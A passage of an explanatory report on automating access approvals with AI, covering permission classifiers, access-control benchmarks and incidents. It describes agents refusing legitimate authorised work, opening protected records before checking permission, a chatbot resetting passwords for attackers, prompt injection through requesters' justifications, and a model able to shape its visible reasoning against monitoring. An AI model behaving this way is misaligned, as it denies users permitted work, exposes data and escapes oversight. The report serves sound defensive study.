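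In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The 17% also partly reflects a design choice. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut wrong denials to about a twentieth of that rate but raised wrong approvals from 6.6% to 17%. That may be a sensible trade for a programmer working on a draft, but a bank deciding who may move money would probably accept more wrong denials to get fewer wrong approvals.

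Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That gap is weak evidence, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, the sessions where serious damage is possible will be concentrated in manual mode, and manual approval will look worse even if it works well.

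Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that got through. Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because these attacks were built to defeat the classifier, the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

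Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Nearly all the protection came from the models rather than the classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. In the same test, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode cut the attack success rate on one of its models from 19% to just under 6%, which is better evidence that an automated approver can stop attacks when the agent is easier to fool. Yan also notes that independent stress tests have found automated permission systems missing some actions they should have stopped.

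### The rollout so far

Users originally had to switch on auto mode themselves. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic started making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and teams. Large companies and customers who use Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code.

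Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. Business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes, and their sessions run longer without human involvement. But Anthropic stopped charging most users for the classifier's computing costs, and administrators can still switch auto mode off.

### Does human approval still protect anything?

After the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, one trade publication ran the headline *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say*. Companies will soon run thousands of agents, and nobody can read all their approval prompts. I think the evidence supports the headline for routine prompts, because human approval stops only one dangerous command in seven and becomes less effective within an hour, so it is mostly a way of assigning blame.

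Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Its engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The customers Vorwerck interviewed also limit what they leave to auto mode. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all his coding, but checks the comments Claude drafts on colleagues' work himself before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has told the classifier not to approve messages to other people.

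*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. It argues that human attention is limited, so a system that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers 500. The 39% rejection rate for plans and Yan's result both fit this. But reducing the number of prompts is not enough, because Anthropic's testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The person also has to understand what the action would do, and probably has to care about the system it would affect.

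People can audit afterwards instead, but that requires a record. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do.

### One action is not an entitlement

Anthropic describes an incident in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, and the classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. The classifier correctly applied least privilege to a real access grant. A tired approver could easily have missed the problem, since cloud roles often have unhelpful names.

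But in auto mode the classifier judges the agent against the user's instructions, so it never had to assess whether the employee should have access to billing data. When someone requests an entitlement, the user's own honesty is in question. A classifier that only checks whether the grant matches the request would approve the support employee's access to the customer database even if she were lying about the refunds or a thief were using her account.

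Anthropic's best protection against persuasion is to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier, which can still compare the action with what the user asked for. This is hard to copy for access requests. The reason for a request is much of what an approver has to judge, so the approver has to read the explanation, even though the person who wrote it wants the request approved. Without the explanation, the system would have only job titles, training records and other facts that a fixed rule could check more simply.

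Approving an entitlement also has longer-lasting consequences than approving an agent's command. The command runs once, but until somebody removes the entitlement, whoever controls the account at the time can take any action it covers. A miss rate that is tolerable for single commands could be far too high for entitlements that last a year.

A database owner also differs from the people behind the 13.6% figure. She may see a few requests a week, knows what the data is for and can phone the requester's manager, whereas they were strangers answering a stream of prompts about a system they didn't own. The figure is therefore a better guide to how a manager handles an 84-line access review than to how she handles a request. None of these studies measured how often an owner like her approves a new request that she should refuse, so a company would have to find that out before replacing her.

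## How accurate are language models at deciding access?

Language models can now apply a complete written policy to a request with very few mistakes, but they do worse when they have to find the relevant facts themselves. For requests that no rule settles, the most detailed study of how models judge them is about phone apps, which are very different from a company's customer database.

### Phone permissions

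*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could answer the permission requests that phone apps make, such as a messaging app asking for the user's photos. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, recruited 307 smartphone users in the US and UK. Each wrote a short statement of preferences about sharing personal information, then decided on a series of requests from popular apps. Together they made 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests.

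Six models then decided the same requests without seeing the statements. The researchers compared the models' answers with what most participants chose, with what each individual chose and, for 12 requests, with an answer they had fixed in advance. Six of those 12 requests were for access essential to something the user was trying to do, such as the camera for a video call, so the right answer was to approve. The other six had no good reason behind them. In one, Instagram asked for the camera after the user liked a post.

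Every model approved all six essential requests. They differed on the rest:

| Who decided | Agreement with the majority, all requests | Refused, out of six that deserved refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 6 |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 84% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 3 |
| Majority of users | – | 4 |

Grok 3 matched the majority of users more often than GPT-5 did, yet it approved three of the six requests it should have refused. The majority is a poor standard for security, because most users approved two of those six. In one of the two, Airbnb asked for the current location of someone planning a trip three months away. GPT-4o's only mistake was to let WhatsApp access a user's photos to delete the blurry ones. Six requests are too few to rank the models, but the researchers noticed that some models approved requests they should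 have refused when the justification sounded plausible, and a dishonest employee would also supply a plausible justification.

Matching individuals' decisions is harder because people disagree. GPT-4o matched individual decisions 66.5% of the time, while refusing every request would have matched about 56%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o each user's preference statement, agreement rose to 70.4%. The effect varied widely between users, with agreement rising by 55 percentage points for one and falling by 33 for another. Some of the users whose agreement fell had written preferences that contradicted their own choices.

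The statements also made GPT-4o stricter. It approved something the user had refused in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%. Mistral's model also became stricter overall, but on the six requests that deserved refusal, such approvals doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. A company that tuned a model to a lenient database owner's habits could have the same problem.

The researchers then showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions along with its reasons. When participants had disagreed with GPT-4o on whether to allow or deny a request, they accepted its answer in 48.6% of cases and rejected it in 42.1%. They accepted about 60% of its answers when they had originally allowed the request, but only 27% when they had originally refused it. GPT-4o may have noticed things people had missed, or it may have written persuasive explanations, and the study can't separate the two. The researchers estimated that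 GPT-4o was right 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request, partly by counting these changes of mind as successes.

The results don't transfer easily to a company. A phone's owner is entitled to decide who sees her photos, so her preference is a reasonable standard, but the support employee's wish to read the customer database doesn't determine whether access should be granted. The researchers also assumed that no app would deliberately try to manipulate the model, and they left corporate access for future work. Models have a lot of information about Android and its most popular apps, but much less about one company's internal systems. All six models are well behind today's, so newer ones would probably score higher, but people would still disagree about which answers are correct.

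### Does the model know when to ask?

A common proposal is to let the model decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a person. This works only if the model is less confident about the harder cases.

Groschupp and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer, "allow" or "deny", while generating it. They compared this with the share of participants who had made the same decision. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so its confidence tended to be lower when people were divided. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was −0.02, so its confidence did not help identify the requests that divided people. Its confidence was also nearly always high, averaging 97%, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o.

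GPT-4.1 matched the majority more often than GPT-4o. A company that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would therefore have seen accuracy improve, without the accuracy figures showing that its referral system had stopped picking out the doubtful cases. GPT-5 did not provide these probabilities, so a company using it would have needed another way to measure confidence.

Agreement among people is only a rough measure of how difficult a decision is, because the majority can be wrong. A company needs a model that is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The company should check calibration separately for grants and denials, since a model could be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident when it grants access.

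Groschupp and colleagues tried separate confidence cut-offs for approving and refusing requests. They let GPT-4o approve a request only at 100% confidence but refuse one at 50%, and referred everything else to the user. GPT-4o decided 64.3% of cases and never approved anything the user had refused, but in 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the user had allowed.

The study's other figures suggest that the two-thirds of requests GPT-4o still decided with the cut-offs in place were nearly all refusals, which would explain why it made no wrong grants. Users refused about 56% of requests. Of all requests, before any cut-off, GPT-4o approved about 10% that the user had refused and refused about 19% that the user had allowed. Refusals therefore made up about 65% of its decisions (56 − 10 + 19), almost exactly the share it still decided with the cut-offs in place. The user would then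 still have had to approve nearly every request that deserved approval.

A model's confidence was more useful in another study of individual preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict what data people would let AI agents use. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when its confidence was high.

### When the rules are already written

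Companies do have rules for many access requests, which makes the right answer easier to define. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reported that a language model made the right decision 98.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based rules and 14.5% for role-based rules. The comparison is unfair, and the test is too easy for the 98.5% to mean much.

Zisad started with seven rules for a system in which students submit and review homework. One rule was that homework needs at least two reviews before anyone can grade it. A program generated 10,000 artificial requests and labelled each one by applying the rules. Zisad then trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on a tenth of this data. Since the rules produced the labels, ordinary software running the same rules would score 100%. The attribute-based system in the comparison was evidently not running the full set of rules, because it got every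 grading request wrong even though "at least two reviews" is an ordinary attribute-based condition.

The published percentages fit a test of 200 requests, of which only 29 deserved approval: 26 uploads, which anyone may make, and three requests to replace homework. A one-line rule that approves uploads and refuses everything else would get 197 of the 200 right, or 98.5%, and would also match the model's other published scores to one decimal place. The model may have learned more than this rule, but this test can't show it. The seven sample decisions also fit the rule. In one, the model refuses a request to grade homework on the grounds that grading needs at least two reviews, although the homework's name suggests it has already had two.

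*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test. It used 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines, which are programs that compute access decisions from formal rules. The engines' decisions served as the correct answers, and 448 of the requests should have been refused. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that companies can download and run themselves, got 99.1% right. It wrongly granted one request and wrongly denied ten. The wrong grant let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 requests it should have refused.

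Models are more useful for deciding access when the policy exists only in ordinary prose. A company with a policy engine has no reason to use a model for this, because the engine always applies its own rules correctly. To test models on prose policies, Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each with two versions that deserved approval and two that did not. For instance, a refund might be permitted under a manager's delegation but forbidden after the manager withdrew the delegation. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions and disagreed on 14. Qwen3.5-27B matched the final labels on all 160 versions in the test.

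That perfect score came from a single run in which the model reasoned before answering. When it answered without reasoning first and in a fixed format, it wrongly refused five or six of the 80 legitimate requests in each run. In three runs with identical instructions, the smaller model approved three, none and 14 of the 80 forbidden requests. When results vary this much, one good test run is weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

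The experiment also showed that a model can look very safe when judged by blocked requests while mostly failing to decide anything. When Jing and colleagues asked for a longer, structured answer, the smaller model gave an unusable reply in about three-quarters of cases, and the system blocked the request each time. The model let through only one or two forbidden requests per run, but it completed no more than 13 of the 80 legitimate ones.

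Adding a second model as a check can also block many legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues calculated that requiring OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to approve every request as well would have stopped Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong grant but refused another 171 legitimate requests. That is worthwhile only if one wrong grant does more damage than 171 wrong denials. The trade-off can be much better when the first model is weak. Requiring Qwen3.5-27B's approval as well as the smaller Qwen model's would have stopped 260 of the smaller model's 261 wrong grants and lost only eight legitimate approvals.

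### When the model has to find the facts

In those tests the model received all the information it needed. An approver in a real company has to look up whether the requester has finished her training or whether a customer has agreed to share his data. Some of the records needed to decide may themselves be restricted.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how accurately language models decide access, using 100 pairs of tasks in simulated companies. In both tasks of a pair, the agent receives a request, such as to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The company's records show that the request is authorised in only one of them. The agent passes only if it does the work in the authorised task and causes no violation in the unauthorised one, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

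The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of pairs, compared with 59.3% for Gemini 4 Neon and 27.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The top two models failed in opposite ways. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely broke a rule but refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon completed 91.7% of the legitimate work and never carried out a forbidden action such as a payment, but in about a third of the unauthorised cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. In the invoice example, it would read the recipient's bank details before discovering that nobody had verified the recipient.

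Across all 11 model set-ups, 78.3% of violations were premature reads of this kind. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by a model that had already seen enough evidence. Zhao and Lin picked many of the tasks because models found them hard, so the pass rates are lower than a company should expect from routine requests. In a separate set of 24 tasks, the four models tested passed every task where looking up the evidence was harmless. On the 12 tasks with restricted records, their pass rates ranged from 31% to 86%. A checklist of about 60 words that named what to confirm, but not the answers, raised every model's pass rate on those tasks to at least 97%.

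The database's owner could write such a checklist, but she would have to know in advance which checks mattered. A more dependable fix is to have an ordinary enforcement point stop the model from opening protected records until the checks have passed.

Enforcement that blocks every forbidden action would prevent all wrong grants of access, but it can't stop a model from refusing authorised requests. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar paired test on ten models from early 2026. They labelled each document with its author and whether the system had verified that author, and listed what the current session was allowed to do. With this information, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40% without it, but still failed to complete about 37% of authorised ones. In many of those failures, the model objected that the data was sensitive, for example because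 it belonged to human resources, even though the user had permission to use it. Some failures occurred because the test cut models off after five turns, but excluding those only lowers the failure rate to about a third.

### Security alerts

Deciding which security alerts to pursue is closely related to deciding access, because dismissing a real alert leaves the attacker's access in place. Here too, models score much higher when someone else has gathered the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 98% of one set of alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%, when each alert came with the recording of network traffic needed to judge it.

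In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the alert and let them search the logs. Each of the five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that came from real attack activity. The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, when they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made accuracy worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

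The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third settles the dispute. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

This is a big improvement on the same alerts, but two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught all 220 without a false alarm, slightly more than the new system's 218. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and at another company the same rules might fire mostly on harmless errors. But the test covers one four-day attack scenario, and the system may do much worse on a different kind of attack.

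### Letting the model write the rules

A model can write the access policy and leave each decision to an ordinary policy engine. This keeps the decisions predictable, but one bad rule produces a wrong decision every time it applies.

Models still make too many mistakes to decide access unchecked. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on 200 written requirements, each with a known correct policy. Only 66% of the policies the model wrote allowed exactly the right requests.

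AutoCedar, the researchers' own system, raised this to 89% with the same model. It breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. A language model then writes the policy, and a verifier (a program that checks every possible request mathematically) compares it with the approved statements. If the policy allows too much, the verifier returns an example of a request the policy should have denied, and the model tries again.

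The verifier can't check whether the approved statements mean what the company intended. In the researchers' example, a musician lets band members download her new album. A model could translate this as "anyone whose role is band member", which would also let members of every other band download it. If the reviewer approves that translation, the verifier will enforce it. In 19 of the 200 cases, AutoCedar finished but returned a policy that was still wrong.

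Other researchers also limit what the model writes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a fixed template, and a conventional program builds the policy from it. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) applies translation to help desk emails at a university, including vague ones such as "Could you please give them access." The model has to work out who "they" are and which service they need, but the translation doesn't determine whether they should have it.

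### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often a language model wrongly grants new entitlements in response to live requests at a company. All the enterprise tests above use simulated companies or sample policies, and none compares models with human approvers on the same tasks. It is therefore hard to say whether a model that scores 60% or 99% would do better than the database's owner.

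A company's past approvals aren't a reliable way to check whether a model's approvals are correct, because approvers may have given them without checking. Someone would have to investigate a sample of the requests the model approved to find out whether each person needed the access.

The simulated tests are also easier than real requests in that the deciding fact is nearly always in the prompt or in a record the model can look up. The right decision on the support employee's request depends on whether she needs customer records to explain the failed refunds, and the company may have no record that shows whether she does.

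## How can automated access decisions go wrong?

Francis, the engineer who argued in the ISC2 article that AI should only advise, uses AI in access management himself. His models flag risky or unusual access and summarise requests for approvers, but a person still decides. His objections to going further rest mostly on his own experience, and published evidence supports some of them better than others. In the two best-documented failures, at Microsoft in 2025 and Meta in 2026, the companies traced the fault to ordinary software around the decision.

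### Reasons that nobody can check

Francis has to be able to tell an auditor why someone kept a privileged permission. He says that most AI systems can't give a clear reason for a decision, and that reasons generated afterwards often lack context.

The record of a decision is what the system stored when it decided: the request, the facts it looked up, the policy in force, the model version and the answer. An explanation is an account of why the decision came out that way, and anyone can write a convincing one later.

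When a fixed rule refuses access, an auditor can find the reason in the record. If the rule requires privacy training and the log shows that the employee's training expired in March, the auditor can apply the rule and get the same refusal. When a language model makes the decision, the record shows its input and output but not how it got from one to the other. The company can ask the model for its reasons, but the explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with the decision. In Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent, for example, the language model justified a score that a formula had already calculated.

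Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could store that text too. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A company can test what affected a model's access decision instead of asking the model to explain it. It can rerun the stored request with one fact changed, such as the requester's department, and see whether the decision changes. It would have to run each version many times, because the same model can respond differently to identical prompts.

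Human approvers often explain their decisions no better. The reviewer who typed question marks into every box left no usable reason, and a manager asked about an approval from six months ago may also invent a sensible explanation. But the company can question her, and she may remember a phone call that was never logged.

Even an accurate record can mislead if it leaves out who started the process. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide it wrote with agencies from four other countries, describes an attacker who gets an AI purchasing agent to approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual job. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and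 open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### Drift

An AI system can become less accurate after it has passed its tests, as people, systems or attackers change. This is called drift. *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (2019) defines it as a growing gap between a model and what it represents.

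If the company moves refunds from customer support to finance in June, a model trained on last year's requests will still treat "I need to find out why a batch of refunds failed" as a normal reason for support staff to read customer data. The model gives the same answers as when it passed its tests, so the error triggers no alarm.

Francis doesn't say how quickly this happens. Written rules also go out of date. A language model that reads the policy with each request applies any edit immediately, so drift is a stronger objection to models that learned from past decisions, which seem to be the kind Francis has worked with most. A model that reads the policy still needs someone to keep the policy and the personnel records up to date.

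An access decision can also become outdated between approval and use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about agents that check their permissions only when they start up. In its example, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent. The agent keeps relying on saved approvals, so the attacker can reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

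### Repeating past mistakes

Francis writes that where past approvals were flawed, AI "automated and amplified those flaws". It automates them because a model trained to predict approvers' decisions will also predict their mistakes.

A model can amplify unneeded access if it treats common access as normal. Suppose six of the ten people on a team can open a payroll folder that none of them needs. The model grants the same access to the next person who joins. Seven of eleven people now have it, so it looks even more normal when the twelfth arrives.

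The usual accuracy test compares a model's decisions with managers' past decisions, so it would not reveal mistakes the model copied from them. If managers approved 1,000 past requests, 100 of them wrongly, a model that approves all 1,000 would agree with the managers 100% of the time. A better model that refuses only the 100 bad requests would score 90%, so a company that chose by this score would pick the worse model.

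*Adaptive ABAC Policy Learning* (2021) proposes an access system that learns by trial and error. It acknowledges that the system will inevitably make some wrong decisions during training, and suggests leaving the old system in charge during that time and using its decisions as feedback. The administrator would switch to the new system once its measured error was low enough. But if the feedback comes from the old system, a low error may only mean that the new one has copied its decisions, including any mistakes. The paper also suggests initially denying access to sensitive resources by default, an approach that doesn't have this weakness.

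A company can avoid much of the problem by giving a language model the written policy instead of old approvals. Past decisions can still reach the model as context. The Access Review Agent, for example, used earlier reviewers' choices as one of its seven signals. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of public real-world datasets among the field's main limitations, so a company will probably have to build its own set of test cases.

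### When the requester writes part of the input

An AI approver has to read a justification that the requester usually wrote, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker using the support employee's account could use the justification box to instruct the model to approve the request regardless of policy.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database could treat anything a visitor typed only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully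 prevent prompt injection.

Models have become much harder to fool, though. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser test scenarios for Claude Opus 5. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the differences between models were large, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
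|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If attempts against GPT 5.6 Sol were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. Retrying therefore helps attackers less than simple multiplication suggests, but it still helps a great deal. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models resisted direct attacks well but did worse against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. An AI approver that looks up tickets and emails would read that kind of content.

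Resisting prompt injection also doesn't protect a model against ordinary lies. "My manager approved this by phone" contains no hidden instruction, but it may be false. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model up to September 2026, yet it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The defence is to check the claim, for example by asking the manager through a separate channel.

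A trick that fools one copy of a model can work on every other copy. Attackers have long talked help-desk staff into resetting passwords too, but a lie that works on one clerk may fail on the next.

Francis also mentions poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. An insider who gets a series of unnecessary access requests approved this year could make next year's model treat similar requests as routine.

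### The confused deputy

A trusted program can do damage on behalf of someone who has fewer access rights than it does, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database but can talk to an agent that is. If the employee asks to see everyone's salary and the agent uses its own access to answer, the employee has got around the restriction without breaking into anything.

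Ordinary software can check the requester's permissions instead of its own. David C describes a version for language models, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no more access than a stranger.

This works for the salary question, but not for a system that grants access. The support employee is asking for access she doesn't have, so an approver limited to her existing permissions could never approve her request. It needs more authority than she has, and it has to use that authority in response to what she writes. The limits on what it may grant therefore have to come from something other than her permissions, such as a policy written by the database's owner.

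### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta rolled out an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers asked it to send a password reset to their own email address, and it did. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they briefly defaced Instagram accounts including the Obama White House's.

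The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. That figure is an upper limit, because Meta can't rule out that the accounts' real owners requested some of the resets. Accounts with a second sign-in step, such as a code sent by text message, appear to have been safe.

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account. News reports mostly described attackers tricking a chatbot. Both descriptions can be true, since attackers only had to ask the chatbot when no code behind it checked the email address.

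The assistant was a confused deputy, whether or not the language model's judgement played a part, because it could start a password reset for accounts the requesters didn't own. A better model might have been more suspicious, but comparing two email addresses would have been far more reliable. Meta switched the tool off and said it would fix that check before relaunching.

According to the Maine listing, the breach began on 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. Thousands of wrong access grants may therefore have gone undetected for up to six weeks.

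### Limits that the model cannot change

A fixed outer policy is a set of rules that ordinary software applies after the model proposes a decision. The proposal has to pass these rules, and an attacker's text can't change them even if it changes the proposal.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) shows why access decisions have to cover the details of each action. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three sets of software for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent may use, but none, by default, checked the values in every call against a fixed policy before running it. If a developer let an agent change where a merchant's money goes, the software would accept any correctly formatted account number, including an attacker's.

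Mellafe Zuvic built a checker that refuses any tool not listed in the policy, any account not on an approved list and any amount above a spending limit. It also refuses a request if it runs into an error. It blocked an unauthorised change of payout account that went through under LangChain's default settings, as well as 48 prepared attempts to get around the checker. It also blocked 29 more unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that learned from each refusal, and it allowed all ten legitimate requests. The tests were small, and the checker's author designed them. An early version also had a bug that let an invalid number past the spending limit, so fixed rules need testing too.

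The model must not be able to influence the access policy. If it can suggest additions to the list of approved accounts, an attacker can try to get an account added. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a related test in which four agents passed along tasks with signed permissions. The signatures alone gave no protection against an attacker who had the signing secret, and only an independent policy check contained the attack.

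Outer limits are especially valuable when a company uses cheap models to handle many requests. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which attackers got the cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the leading models.

For the customer database, the policy could let the model grant only read access, only to staff with current privacy training, and for no more than 14 days. A thief who deceived the model couldn't get administrator rights, but could still copy the whole database on the first day. An outer policy reduces the blast radius, the damage one wrong decision could cause, but doesn't improve the decisions the model makes within its limits.

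### Secrets in the access data

Lists of who can open which files are sensitive. If the finance director, the chief lawyer and two outside bankers all get access to a new folder in the same week, the company may be about to buy another company. Few employees can see all those grants together, but an AI system that looks for unusual requests may need to. Francis worries that the system could reveal what it has inferred. A refusal that mentions "the acquisition team" would reveal a possible purchase to anyone who tried to open the folder.

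He cites no incident, so there is less evidence for this risk than for manipulation. But Surapani and colleagues name limits on combining data as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

The company can make a leak less likely by showing requesters only a yes or no and a reason from a fixed list, and keeping the details for auditors. It can also give the model less data that it could reveal, although this may make the model's decisions worse and conflicts with Tony Redmond's advice that agents should use all the data available.

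### The Entra lockouts

On Saturday 19 April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, locked out people at many companies. It had marked their accounts as high risk because their passwords had supposedly leaked. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that even people who sign in without passwords lost access.

SOCRadar's *Microsoft Entra Account Lockouts Explained (FAQ on the MACE Credential Revocation Alerts)* (2025) cites one IT provider that said nearly a third of its user accounts locked within an hour, and another that counted more than 20,000 alerts overnight. These figures come from administrators' reports, so they are only a rough guide to the scale of the lockouts.

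Administrators blamed a new Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the lockouts. Microsoft gave a different explanation. On 18 April it had discovered that it was storing copies of some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in. When it cancelled those tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts about leaked passwords.

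The two explanations are compatible. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one lockout through the audit log. MACE appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April and reset the account's tokens within about a minute. Microsoft therefore probably used MACE to cancel the tokens, which it needed to do because of the storage mistake.

The dates also conflict. Microsoft said the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but the log entry falls within those hours on 19 April. Vumetric's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) also lists a 19 April news report about the lockouts, so Microsoft's date is almost certainly one day late. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) puts the start on the evening of the 18th, which in much of North America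 would match the early hours of 19 April UTC.

This was a failure of automation, not of an AI model's judgement. A maintenance job generated a false report that certain credentials had leaked, and automatic rules acted on it. One user quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) received an error code for a conditional access policy, the kind of rule a company's administrator sets up. Such a rule worked as the administrator intended, but it acted on false information.

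An AI model that trusted the same alert would have made the same mistake. This is correlated error, in which many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% wrong on average, it could make ten scattered mistakes every day, which a help desk can handle, or 3,650 on one morning a year. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a company can't use it alone to tell which kind of system it has.

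An administrator quoted by TechRadar said that the affected accounts showed no risky sign-ins or other warnings, which suggested that the lockouts were mistaken. Requiring a second, unrelated sign of trouble before locking an account would have prevented many of the lockouts, though it would also slow the response to some real attacks. Another option is to pause automatic lockouts and call a person when the number of lockouts jumps far above normal.

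The mistake was at least easy to notice and undo. News of it spread the same day, and administrators could restore access by marking users as safe or resetting their passwords. The Instagram takeovers, in which access was wrongly granted, went on for much longer.

### Using a second model as a check

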